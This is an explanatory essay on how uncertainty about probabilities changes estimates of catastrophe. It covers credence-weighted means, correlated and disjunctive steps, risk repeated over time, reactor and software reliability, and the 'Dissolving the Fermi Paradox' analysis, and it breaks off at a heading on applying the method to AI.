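# Does more uncertainty make catastrophe look more likely or less likely?

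## What does it mean to be uncertain about a probability?

Some catastrophes have never happened, or have happened too rarely for analysts to estimate a rate from past cases. Analysts usually break such an event into steps that must all occur, give each step a probability, and multiply these probabilities to get a multiplicative estimate. Engineers have made such estimates for reactor accidents, astronomers for alien civilisations, and forecasters for the dangers of new technologies.

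Admitting uncertainty about a probability can make a catastrophe look less likely. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and an analyst gives each a probability of 50%. The estimated risk is 50% × 50%, or 25%. The analyst then concedes that 50% was only a midpoint, and that each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. There are now four equally likely combinations: one gives a risk of 81%, two give 9%, and one gives 1%. The median is 9%, so the danger seems to have shrunk by almost two thirds, although the analyst has learned nothing new and the risk itself hasn't changed. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, by Alex Bates, brought this puzzle to prominence by recalculating a survey of opinion about AI catastrophe in a similar way.

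When an estimate multiplies the probabilities of several steps, each one must be a conditional probability, meaning the probability of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a person will be locked out tonight if she forgets her keys and her flatmate is out. She has a 10% chance of forgetting her keys. If the flatmate has a 50% chance of being out whether or not she forgets them, her chance of being locked out is 5%. But if she mostly forgets them on holiday mornings, when the flatmate also tends to be away, the probability that the flatmate is out *given that* she has forgotten her keys might be 80%, which raises the answer to 8%.

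### From a spread of risks to one probability

An engineer is inspecting an old dam before a flood and cannot tell what its foundations rest on. She is 40% confident that they rest on clay, in which case she thinks the dam has a 70% chance of failing. She is 60% confident that they rest on rock, in which case she thinks the chance is 45%.

The 40% and the 60% are credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability that the person would bet on. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define the scale using a lottery basket of a thousand numbered coupons. A credence of 0.632 is the confidence one has, before drawing a coupon blindfolded, that its number will be 632 or lower. The 70% and the 45% are risks in a world. A risk in a world is the probability of catastrophe if one particular hypothesis about how things stand is true.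 Much of the confusion in this subject comes from mixing up credences and risks. The sentence "There is a 40% chance that the risk is 70%" makes sense because the 40% is a credence and the 70% is a risk in a world.

If the engineer has to bet on the dam, she needs one number. She gets it by weighting each risk by her credence in the world it belongs to:

0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.28 + 0.27 = 0.55

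Her probability that the dam will fail is 55%, and using any other figure would expose her to a sure loss. Suppose she used 50% and sold an opponent, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the dam fails. The opponent then offers her two tickets, one paying a dollar if the dam fails and rests on clay, the other paying a dollar if it fails and rests on rock. By her own figures these are worth 28 cents and 27 cents, so she pays 55 cents for the pair. Together they pay out exactly when the ticket she sold does, so she loses five cents whether or not the dam fails. In *Higher Order Probabilities*, which dates from 1987, Kyburg (2013) states the general rule that a person's probability must equal the credence-weighted mean of the probabilities that the person thinks possible, or a bettor can exploit the gap at any stakes. Kyburg concludes that the two layers have no conceptual advantage over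 one joint distribution covering hypotheses and outcomes together.

The same sum works when the hypotheses run together in a continuum. Someone produces a coin that may be biased to any degree, tosses it three times, and gets three heads. How likely is a fourth? With no information about the coin, one might begin with a uniform prior, which spreads credence evenly over every bias from 0 (always tails) to 1 (always heads). The probability of heads on the first toss is then 50%. The three heads shift that credence. A coin with a 90% chance of heads produces three in a row 72.9% of the time, a fair coin 12.5% of the time, and a coin with a 10% chance only 0.1% of the time, so the high biases gain at the expense of the low ones. In symbols, the credence attached to a bias *b* becomes proportional to *b*³. Averaging over all the biases gives

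∫ *b* × 4*b*³ d*b* = 4/5 (from 0 to 1)

or 80%. The calculation is an old one. The philosopher John Norton recounts how Laplace used it for the sunrise, treating each morning as an independent trial; after *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability of another is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The answer does depend on the prior. A person who had taken the coin from a shop till would start with nearly all her credence close to 50%, and three heads would hardly move her.

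### What the single number leaves out

An 80% probability of heads is all anyone needs for one bet on the next toss, but it isn't enough to work out the probability for the following toss once that result is known. If the fourth toss comes up tails, the probability of heads on the fifth falls to 67%. If the coin had come with a certificate that its bias was exactly 80%, the probability would have stayed at 80%. Someone who had recorded only the 80%, and not the spread around it, would not know whether to lower it after the tail.

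Kaplan and Garrick make a related point by asking what the probability of heads is on a coin's next toss, and what share of 10,000 tosses will be heads. The first answer is a single number, while the second is a curve showing how much credence to give each possible share. One can calculate the number from the curve, but not the reverse. They conclude that a single number is "not a big enough concept" to communicate risk.

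The spread also matters when two events depend on the same unknown probability. A comment on the forum post *stats4ea uncertain probabilities* considers two people deciding whether to meet, when the right choice depends on whether both have a certain condition. Each person's probability of having it is 50% on average. If credence is concentrated tightly around 50%, the chance that both have it is about 26%. If credence is concentrated near 0% and 100%, so that almost everyone has the condition or almost no one does, the average is still 50% but the chance that both have it rises to about 46%. With the payoffs in the example, that changes the better decision from staying apart to meeting.

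Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that probability is often the wrong tool when the main difficulty is ignorance rather than randomness. Lohn imagines a six-sided die with only three faces seen, one with a star and two blank. Going by those faces, the probability of rolling a star might reasonably be 1/3. But the evidence shows only that the chance is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief, and at most 4/6, the Plausibility, since all three unseen faces could have stars. On this view, an expert who reports a 0.25 probability of catastrophe might have strong evidence on both sides, with 25% certainty of catastrophe and 75% certainty of none. Or the expert might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% certainty of catastrophe, 0.3% certainty of none, and ignorance about the rest.

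Lohn is right that a policymaker who hears only "0.25" has lost something important, but recovering it may not require anything other than probability. The hidden faces of the die carry zero, one, two or three stars, so the chance of a star is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6. Belief and Plausibility are the lowest and highest of these values, and 1/3 is the average for someone who expects one star among the hidden faces. The two terms come from the theory of evidence developed by Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer. *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl 2013), also a paper from 1987, gives a counterexample to that theory. A defective machine makes coins, of which 49% have two heads, 49% have two tails and 2% are fair. The probability of heads is 50%, but no sensible person would feel sure of that figure. Yet because the proportions are exact, Dempster–Shafer theory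 gives no interval to express the doubt. Ordinary probability expresses it well enough by showing how the figure would change as the coin is tossed. A single head raises the probability of another head to 99%. A head and a tail together prove the coin fair, so the figure returns to 50% and stays there.

### Is there a true risk to be uncertain about?

A sceptic may accept all this for coins but reject it for catastrophes. Anyone can measure a coin's physical bias by tossing it often enough, but nobody can run this century ten thousand times to see how often civilisation ends. The sceptic may therefore ask what fact "the true risk is 9%" could describe. An appendix to a National Academies report describes the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov's notion of objective chance as the limit of a relative frequency, on which everyone agrees although no one can ever observe it. If uncertainty about a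 probability has to be uncertainty about that kind of chance, then talk of high-risk and low-risk worlds seems empty for events that can happen only once. Pearl points out that once we see whether the event has happened, its probability is one or zero, and no observation ever confirms a value in between.

Pearl, following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, replies that one can be unsure of a probability without assuming that objective chances exist. It means being aware of reasonably likely contingencies that would change the probability substantially if one learned of them. Pearl's example is a coin minted in the basement of an unscrupulous gambler. It may be fair (credence 80%), loaded to give 60% heads (10%), or loaded to give 40% heads (10%). The betting probability of heads is 50%, the same as for an ordinary coin, but here one can name things that would shift it, such as a confession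 from the gambler. The engineer at the dam is in the same position. Her two risks are what she would estimate after drilling a borehole and finding clay or rock, and neither has to be a property of the dam itself.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes reached a similar view by asking, in *Probability Theory* (2003), how a reasoning robot might store general conclusions instead of a growing pile of isolated facts. He introduced an unusual proposition: whatever other evidence turns up, I will assign probability *p* to this claim. *Ap distribution* (2024), an explainer of the idea, suggests reading the proposition as shorthand for an endless body of evidence that would settle one's opinion at *p*. On this reading, spreading credence over such propositions, one for each value of *p*, amounts to forecasting where one's opinion would end up. The average of that forecast is the ordinary probability of the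 claim.

The contingencies matter even if nobody is about to investigate them. Pearl considers a patient with a 10% chance of stomach cancer who refuses to answer any questions. The doctor can be certain that no interview will change the estimate, but that doesn't make the doctor more confident in the 10%. Confidence in a probability depends on how much it differs across the hypotheses that are still plausible.

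On this reply, the spread depends on which hypotheses one chooses to separate. A physicist who knew the exact speed and angle of a toss could predict how the coin would land, so if we divide the possibilities finely enough, every world has a risk of either 0 or 100%. De Finetti himself warned that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any spread one likes around the same probability. Pearl tries to limit the choice by admitting only causes. This excludes, for example, a hidden bell that rings when the coin lands heads. Hearing the bell would reveal the result, but its existence doesn't make anyone less sure that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Pearl's restriction still leaves a lot of freedom, so a claim such as "we probably live in a low-risk world" means little until the speaker has described the worlds. The weighted mean doesn't depend on how the possibilities are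 divided. As long as the engineer's credences are consistent, she arrives at 55% whether she divides them by foundations, by the age of the concrete, or by both.

### Three averages

Much of the argument about uncertain risks depends on which average people use to summarise the range of possible risks. Suppose three equally credible hypotheses imply risks of 10%, 10% and 75%.

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, so the mean of 10%, 10% and 75% is about 32%. If each estimate is weighted by the credence placed in it, the arithmetic mean is the betting probability.

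The median is the middle value, with half of the credence above it and half below. Here it is 10%. If the third risk were 99% instead of 75%, the median would still be 10%.

The geometric mean of three odds is the cube root of their product. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9, and a 75% risk has odds of 3 to 1, or 3. Multiplying the three odds gives 1/9 × 1/9 × 3 = 1/27. The cube root is 1/3, and odds of 1 to 3 correspond to a probability of 25%.

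So the same state of opinion yields 32%, 10% or 25%, depending on the type of average. The analyst with the two-step catastrophe also switched averages, since the 9% was a median. The arithmetic mean of the four combinations is (81 + 9 + 9 + 1)/4, or 25%, the same as before the analyst expressed any doubt. However, that calculation assumed that the doubts about the two steps were independent.

This leaves three questions. Does uncertainty about the steps ever change the probability of catastrophe itself, or only the number chosen to summarise it? If admitting doubt can lower the estimate, are we safer when we know less? And when research removes the doubt, should we expect the estimate to rise or fall, and does the danger change with it?

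## When does uncertainty about the steps change the probability of catastrophe?

When the analyst with the two-step catastrophe replaced 50% with an even chance of 10% or 90% at each step, the median fell but the probability of catastrophe stayed at 25%. This result assumes that the analyst's doubts about the first step are unrelated to the doubts about the second, and that the mean for each step remains 50%. If either assumption fails, the probability of catastrophe can rise or fall.

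### Independent steps

Let *p* be the probability of the first step in a particular world, and *q* the probability of the second step in that world once the first has happened. Each is either 10% or 90%. If learning *p* would tell the analyst nothing about *q*, each of the four combinations has a credence of ¼, and the probability of catastrophe is

¼(0.9 × 0.9) + ¼(0.9 × 0.1) + ¼(0.1 × 0.9) + ¼(0.1 × 0.1) = 0.25

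The same sum can be written as a product:

(½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1) × (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1) = 0.5 × 0.5

Each bracket is the mean of one step. The sum splits in two because the credence in each combination, ¼, is itself the product of the credences in its parts, ½ and ½. Writing E for the credence-weighted mean, the general rule for independent factors is

E[*pq*] = E[*p*] × E[*q*]

If the steps are independent, the mean of the product of their probabilities is the product of their mean probabilities, regardless of the number of steps or the width and shape of the distributions. For example, if six such steps are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, the mean probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, just as it would be if each step were known to be 50%. The median is only 0.07%, the probability of catastrophe when three steps are at 90% and three are at 10%.

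Nuclear engineers generally can't rely on this rule, because the failure probabilities of similar components are estimated from the same data, according to Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A PRA, or probabilistic risk assessment, models the combinations of failures that could damage a reactor. If every pump, valve and operator action had its own independent record of failures, analysts could enter the mean probability of each failure and the model would produce the true mean risk, which would save a lot of computing.

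### Steps that rise and fall together

Suppose the analyst realises that both steps depend on the same unknown fact, such as how well governments cope with emergencies. Each step has a 90% chance of happening if they cope badly and a 10% chance if they cope well. Only two worlds remain, with risks of 81% and 1%. If these worlds are equally likely, the probability of catastrophe is 41%.

Now suppose that whatever makes one step likely makes the other unlikely. In each world, one step then has a 90% chance of happening and the other has a 10% chance. The risk of catastrophe is 90% × 10% = 9% in both worlds, so the overall probability is also 9%.

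The analyst's opinion about each step, taken by itself, is the same in all these cases. What differs is the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together:

Cov(*p*, *q*) = E[(*p* − E[*p*]) × (*q* − E[*q*])]

Multiplying out the brackets and rearranging gives

E[*pq*] = E[*p*] × E[*q*] + Cov(*p*, *q*)

In the example, each step's probability is always 40 percentage points above or below its mean. If the steps move together, the two deviations have the same sign, so their product is always 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Adding this to 0.25, the product of the means, gives a 41% probability of catastrophe. If the steps move in opposite directions, the product of the deviations is −0.16 and the probability is 9%. If they are independent, the positive and negative products cancel and the probability is 25%. In general, the probability is 0.25 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between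 the steps, from −1 to 1. A correlation of 0.5 gives 33%.

The effect of dependence grows quickly with the number of steps. If the six steps in the longer example all have probability 0.9 or all have probability 0.1, with equal chance, the probability of catastrophe is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.1⁶, or about 27%. It is only 1.6% if the steps' probabilities are independent of each other.

The analyst can also reach 41% by making the second step's probability conditional on the first. The first step is nine times as likely in the bad world, where governments cope badly, so if it happens, the analyst's credence in that world should rise from 50% to 90%. The probability of the second step is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and 50% × 82% = 41%. The estimate rises from 25% to 41% because the first step is evidence about the second, which the lower figure ignored, and not because uncertainty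 adds risk by itself.

Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, calls two failures positively dependent when the probability that both happen exceeds the product of their separate probabilities. Failures can be dependent in this way for two different reasons. One is a common-cause failure, such as a flood that disables two pumps at once. This possibility links the pumps even for someone who knows every failure rate exactly. The other is a state-of-knowledge correlation, which links the pumps for an engineer who has estimated their failure rates from the same records, even if the pumps fail independently of each other. If those records make pumps look more reliable than they are, the engineer is wrong about both. Drouin and colleagues warn that accounting for one of these links doesn't account for the other.

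To include a state-of-knowledge correlation in a simulation, the engineer draws one failure rate from the shared distribution, uses it for every pump in the group, and repeats this many times. NASA analysts Collier and Reistle (2024), in *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, did this for a pair of failures that must both occur. Each had a mean probability of 10%, with a 95th percentile five times the median. If the two are independent, the mean probability that both happen is 1%. When the analysts used the same draw for both failures in each of 20,000 runs, the mean was 2.6%. The difference is the covariance of *p* and *q*, which equals the variance when they are the same unknown number. Here the variance is 0.016, and 0.010 + 0.016 = 0.026. With three such failures, the same distribution gives a mean probability of about 1.8% that all three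 occur, instead of 0.1%.

The size of this effect depends on the model. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), a guide from the US electricity industry's research institute, reports that the correlation raised the estimated frequency of core damage by less than 10% in several sample plant models. Many of a reactor's very large number of possible accident sequences don't need two similar components to fail. The effect can be large in sequences that do, such as those in which several valves rupture at once. It also depends heavily on how wide the uncertainty is. If the 95th percentile for each of two matched failures is three times the median, the total stays within 10% of the simple calculation, according to EPRI, as long as sequences that need both failures make up less than about 18% of the total. If the 95th percentile is ten times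 the median, the limit drops to about 2%.

The reassuring result from nuclear plants doesn't apply to a typical multiplicative estimate of a catastrophe, which is much more sensitive to uncertainty about its steps. Such an estimate has only a handful of steps, all in a single chain, and each may be very uncertain.

Uncertain quantities can also be negatively correlated. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines a cost-effectiveness model of spending on protection against biological catastrophes. The model multiplies separate estimates of the number of catastrophes per century, the life-years at stake, and the fraction of the risk that the spending would remove. Thorstad objects that the first two have a strong negative correlation, because a riskier future contains fewer expected lives to lose. Multiplying their separate means therefore overstates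 the expected loss. Thorstad also claims that multiplying means is correct only if the product never varies, which is too strong because independence would be enough, though independence isn't plausible in this case.

### What did the original number stand for?

So far the analyst's original 50% has remained the mean for each step. But when people give a best guess and a range around it, they often mean the guess as a middle value that could be too high or too low by the same factor.

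Suppose a second analyst starts with 30% for each step and multiplies them to get 9%. She then concedes that each figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, so each step is now equally likely to be 10% or 90%. She now holds exactly the same opinion as the first analyst. Her probability of catastrophe has risen from 9% to 25%, though her median risk stays at 9%. Admitting uncertainty raised her probability but not the first analyst's, only because they started from different estimates.

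Her estimate rises because multiplying a probability by a factor changes it more than dividing it by the same factor. Multiplying 30% by three adds 60 percentage points, while dividing it by three takes away only 20.

Risk analysts often describe this kind of doubt with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the unknown quantity follows the familiar bell curve. If the bell curve has centre μ and standard deviation σ, half of the credence lies below μ, so the median of the quantity itself is exp(μ). Its mean is exp(μ + σ²/2). Hence

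mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Suppose a risk has a median of 1% and a 90% interval from 0.1% to 10%, a factor of ten each way. If the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve, that interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the median, so σ is ln(10)/1.645, or about 1.40. The probability of catastrophe is the mean, which is exp(σ²/2), or about 2.7, times the median. That gives about 2.7%. With a range of a factor of three each way, it would be about 1.25%. The corrections multiply across independent steps, so the product of three medians, each with a range of a factor of ten each way, is about 19 times smaller than the mean.

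In the first of these examples, about 76% of the credence lies below the mean of 2.7%. A person can therefore believe that the risk is probably below 2.7% and still be right to bet at 2.7%. Reactor studies show the same pattern. The mean in a typical assessment falls around the 70th to 80th percentile, according to a 1997 paper by the Commission's staff that Drouin and colleagues cite. Whether to act on the mean is a separate question from how uncertainty changes it.

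The log-normal formula works only for small risks, because a log-normal distribution has no upper limit and a probability cannot exceed 100%. With a median of 1% and a range of a factor of ten, only about one draw in two thousand exceeds 100%, but the problem becomes serious with larger probabilities. Collier and Reistle consider a failure probability with a log-normal mean of 50% and a 95th percentile five times the median. Simulation software typically discards impossible values or cuts off the tail, and either method reduces the mean to 33%. The estimated risk then falls because of how the software handles an unsuitable distribution, even though the analyst's beliefs about the danger haven't changed.

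An estimator can avoid much of this confusion by asking what her original number stood for. If it was the probability at which she would have bet, it was already a mean, so spelling out the doubts behind it should not change it. If it was the middle of a range, she had not yet worked out her betting probability.

### When either route is enough

All the examples up to now use a conjunctive model, in which catastrophe needs every one of several conditions. In a disjunctive model, any one of them is enough. Suppose the 10%-or-90% probabilities now belong to two separate routes to catastrophe, and that within any one world the routes operate independently. The world escapes only if both routes fail to produce a catastrophe, so its risk is

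1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = *p* + *q* − *pq*

If the doubts about the two routes are independent, the mean probability of catastrophe is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25, or 75%, the same as for two routes known to be 50%. If the routes are either both dangerous or both safe, the risk is 99% in the first case and 19% in the second, so the mean falls to 59%. If one route is dangerous exactly when the other is safe, the risk is 91% either way.

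A positive covariance now lowers the probability of catastrophe instead of raising it, because the product *pq* has a minus sign. In the dangerous world, the first route already makes catastrophe 90% likely, so the second raises this only to 99%. If the dangerous routes belong to different worlds, each adds nearly its full probability of catastrophe.

Estimates based on the same component data can thus be too pessimistic for one machine and too optimistic for another. A machine with a backup pump fails only if both pumps fail, so shared uncertainty about the pumps makes failure more likely than it would appear from multiplying their mean failure probabilities. If a machine needs both pumps, it fails when either one does, and shared uncertainty makes failure less likely than the separate means would imply. Many real systems combine the two arrangements, with several possible accidents that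 each require several failures. Whether correlated uncertainties raise or lower the total probability therefore depends on where they enter the model.

### Facing the same unknown risk again and again

Some dangers recur. Thorstad distinguishes the risk in one period, such as a century, from the cumulative risk of at least one catastrophe over many periods. If the risk per century is *r*, the cumulative risk over *N* centuries is

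1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

With a risk known to be 1% per century, the probability of catastrophe within 100 centuries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Suppose instead that the risk is the same in every century but equally likely to be 0% or 2%, so that the mean is still 1%. The probability of catastrophe within 100 centuries is then zero if the risk is 0%, and 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, if it is 2%. The average of the two is 43%, so uncertainty has lowered the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points.

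The reason is Jensen's inequality, a theorem about convex curves, which bend upwards. A straight line joining two points on such a curve lies above it, so the average height of the two points is greater than the curve's height midway between them. The chance of surviving, (1 − *r*)^*N*, is a convex curve in *r* whenever *N* is greater than 1. Over 100 centuries, it is 100% at *r* = 0%, 37% at *r* = 1%, and 13% at *r* = 2%. The average of the first and last figures is 57%, well above the 37% in the middle, so catastrophe is less likely if *r* has an even chance of being 0% or 2% than if it is certain to be 1%.

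This is closely related to the case of two routes. A disaster in any century is enough, and because every century has the same unknown risk, the risks rise and fall together perfectly. For two centuries the algebra is the same as for two correlated steps:

E[(1 − *r*)²] = (1 − E[*r*])² + Var(*r*)

The gain in survival equals the variance, and this gain disappears if the risks aren't shared between centuries. Suppose a new coin toss in each century decides whether that century's risk is 0% or 2%. The chances of surviving each century are then independent, so their means multiply and the cumulative risk returns to 63%.

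Uncertainty about the risk per century can lower the probability of catastrophe, but ignorance itself doesn't protect anyone. If civilisation could recover after each disaster, the expected number of disasters in 100 centuries would be one, whether the risk per century is known to be 1% or is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. In the uncertain case, the expected number would be two if the risk is 2% and zero if it is 0%. But if the first disaster ends civilisation, later ones make no difference. Uncertainty shifts some of the expected disasters to the 2% case, where an earlier disaster has probably already ended civilisation.

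In *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand*, Strigini and Wright (2014) work out how large the effect can be. They have in mind safety-critical software, which may contain an unknown design fault, and which must respond correctly every time a machine demands it. If the mean probability of failure per demand is *m*, the chance of surviving *t* demands is lowest when the probability is known to be exactly *m*. It is highest when there is a credence of *m* that the system always fails and a credence of 1 − *m* that it never does. So

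(1 − *m*)^*t* ≤ chance of survival ≤ 1 − *m*

If we know only that a risk has a mean of 1% per century, the probability of catastrophe within 100 centuries could be anything from 1% to 63%.

Uncertainty about the failure probability per demand can reverse which of two systems is more likely to survive. Strigini and Wright imagine one system with a failure probability known to be very close to 1 in 10,000, which has a 90.5% chance of surviving 1,000 demands. Another has a mean failure probability of 1 in 100, but it is almost certainly either perfect or useless, and its chance of surviving is close to 99%. The second system is almost ten times less likely to fail over those 1,000 demands, even though its mean failure probability per demand is a hundred times higher.

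They also prove that moving two portions of credence further apart while keeping the mean fixed always improves the chance of survival. Higher variance doesn't always do so, since even two distributions with the same mean and variance can give different chances of survival.

These results contradict the common idea that assuming more uncertainty is more cautious. Suppose a company and a safety regulator agree on the mean failure probability of a new system, but the regulator insists on a wide interval around it to guard against overconfidence. According to Strigini and Wright, the wider interval raises the predicted chance of an accident-free life, which makes it the more optimistic assumption. They find the same mistake in published guidance for nuclear risk assessment, which treats wider distributions as conservative.

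Their argument depends on the parties having agreed on a mean. If they had agreed on a median, widening the range would also raise the mean, and the two effects would work in opposite directions. Suppose the log-normal risk with a median of 1% and a range of a factor of ten each way is an unknown risk per century. Compared with a risk known to be 1%, it raises the probability of catastrophe from 1% to 2.7% in the first century, and from about 10% to 18% over ten centuries. Over a hundred centuries, it lowers the probability slightly, from 63% to about 61%. Even a 1% risk is likely to end in catastrophe over that long a period, so the chance that the risk is higher adds less to the probability than the chance that it is far lower takes away.

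The result also does not extend automatically to systems with several unknown parts. Consider a component and its backup, each with a mean failure probability of 1% per demand. If both probabilities are known exactly, the chance that both components fail on the same demand at least once in 100 demands is about 1%. If the probabilities are equally likely to be both 0% or both 2%, that chance is about 2%. For a given average risk per demand, uncertainty still makes survival over many demands more likely, but here the shared uncertainty also doubles the average risk, which has a larger effect. Strigini and Wright show that, for such backup systems, using the mean for each component is guaranteed to give a pessimistic answer only when the system is too unreliable for most purposes.

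### Which way the probability moves

How adding uncertainty changes the probability of catastrophe therefore depends on which number stays fixed, how the unknown probabilities relate to one another, and whether catastrophe requires all of the conditions or just one. The table compares each uncertain case with the corresponding case in which the probabilities are known.

| What leads to catastrophe | What stays fixed | How the unknown probabilities relate | Probability of catastrophe |
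|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps together | Mean of each step, 50% | Independent | Stays at 25% |
| Both steps together | Mean of each step, 50% | Rise and fall together | Rises from 25% to 41% |
| Both steps together | Mean of each step, 50% | Move in opposite directions | Falls from 25% to 9% |
| Both steps together | Median risk, 9% | Independent | Rises from 9% to 25% |
| A single step | Median, 1%, with a range of a factor of ten each way | Only one unknown | Rises from 1% to 2.7% |
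| Either of two routes | Mean of each route, 50% | Independent | Stays at 75% |
| Either of two routes | Mean of each route, 50% | Rise and fall together | Falls from 75% to 59% |
| Either of two routes | Mean of each route, 50% | Move in opposite directions | Rises from 75% to 91% |
| A disaster in any of 100 centuries | Mean per century, 1% | A fresh 0% or 2% each century | Stays at 63% |
| A disaster in any of 100 centuries | Mean per century, 1% | The same unknown 0% or 2% every century | Falls from 63% to 43% |
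| A disaster in any of 100 centuries | Median per century, 1%, with a range of a factor of ten each way | The same unknown risk every century | Falls from 63% to 61% |

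## Did uncertainty make aliens, and then AI catastrophe, less likely?

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where all the aliens were. Our galaxy has so many stars that, even if each had only a small chance of hosting intelligent life, it seems there should be many civilisations, yet astronomers have found no sign of any. This conflict is known as the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that it arises only because people calculate with single best guesses for quantities that are uncertain by many powers of ten. In 2022, Bates applied their method to AI and concluded that the danger was probably much smaller than most people who study it believed.

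### An empty galaxy

The Drake equation, devised by the astronomer Frank Drake, estimates the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect. It multiplies seven factors: the rate at which stars form, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each such star, the fraction of those planets where life begins, the fraction of planets with life where intelligence develops, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and the number of years they stay detectable. The result, *N*, is an expected number, so it can be far above or far below one.

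Sandberg and colleagues begin with a toy model in which nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilisation arises around any one star. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally credible. An astronomer who ignores the ranges uses the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor and gets 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average. The chance of there being none is then about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so an empty galaxy looks all but impossible.

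An astronomer can instead keep the ranges by drawing each factor at random from between 0 and 0.2, calculating the chance of an empty galaxy with those values, and repeating this many times. The chance of an empty galaxy then averages 21.45%, so finding no sign of aliens would not be very surprising.

Because the factors are independent, the mean of their product is still one in a billion per star, and the expected number of civilisations is still 100. But half of the draws imply fewer than nine civilisations, and many imply less than one, while about one in fifty implies more than a thousand. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* gives a simpler example. If God tosses a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that we are alone.

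The mechanism is the one that lowers the chance of disaster when civilisation faces the same unknown risk every century, except that the repeated trials are stars instead of centuries. If the expected number of civilisations is *N*, the chance of an empty galaxy is very close to e^(−*N*), a convex curve. At *N* = 100 the chance is already practically zero, so raising *N* to 10,000 can hardly reduce it, but lowering *N* to 0.1 raises it to 90%.

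Instead of invented numbers, Sandberg and colleagues used dozens of published estimates of *N*, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million. Of these, 64% were above 100, and anyone who accepted one of them would face the full paradox. The researchers then split the estimates into their factors, drew one published value for each factor at random, regardless of who had proposed it, and multiplied the values. They repeated this many times. The resulting estimates had a mean of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% were below one, which the researchers used as a close approximation to the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. About 10% were below 10⁻¹⁰, low enough to leave us alone in the observable universe. When they resampled the data to check whether a few outliers were responsible, the 30% could have been anywhere from 27% to 52%, and the 10% anywhere from 0.2% to 20%.

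Published guesses may understate what scientists don't know, so "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" also makes its own assessment of each factor in the Drake equation. For most factors it uses a log-uniform distribution, which gives equal probability to each power of ten. A value between 1 and 10 is then as likely as one between 10 and 100.

| Factor | Range of values |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
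| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| Fraction of habitable planets where life begins | From practically 0 to 1 |
| Fraction of those where intelligence develops | 0.001 to 1 |
| Fraction of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

The origin of life is by far the most uncertain factor. Nobody knows how the first replicating molecules formed. If they had to assemble by chance, the odds against them grow exponentially with their size, so moderate uncertainty about their size makes the odds enormously uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues modeled the rate at which life begins with a log-normal distribution that has a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. Its median is one event per habitable planet, a generous figure that works against their conclusion.

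With these ranges, the mean of *N* was 27 million and the median was 0.32. The chance that we are alone in the galaxy was 52%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was 38%. As a check on the mean that needs no simulation, multiplying the separate means of the seven factors gives about 28 million. So an astronomer who looked only at the mean would expect a crowded galaxy, even though we are slightly more likely than not to be alone in it.

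Uncertainty about the origin of life affects the chance that we are alone in the observable universe more than the chance that we are alone in the galaxy. If the fraction of planets where life begins had the same range as the fraction where intelligence develops, 0.001 to 1, the smallest value of *N* that the table allows would be 10⁻⁸. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe would then drop to almost nothing, but the chance that we are alone in the galaxy would still be about a quarter. Ordinary scientific disagreement is therefore enough to make an empty galaxy unsurprising, but it takes extreme doubt about how life begins to make the same true of the universe. That doubt is enough even with every other factor fixed at the most optimistic value in the literature, where the model still gave a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 32% chance that we are alone in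 the observable universe.

None of these figures take into account that we have seen no sign of aliens. Including that evidence raises the 52% to between 53% and 99.6%. The low end comes from finding no civilisation around a sample of 1,000 stars, and the high end from no civilisation seeming to have spread across the galaxy and reached us.

In this model, the silence mostly lowers the estimate of the factor we know least about, the fraction of planets where life begins. The median for that fraction falls by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence, while the median lifetime of a civilisation falls by a factor of about two at most. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is very weak evidence about whether humanity will soon go extinct, although some people have taken it as a sign that civilisations tend to destroy themselves before they can travel or be heard.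 Their conclusion would change if the early steps were much less uncertain, with a combined range of under seven powers of ten.

### The method applied to AI

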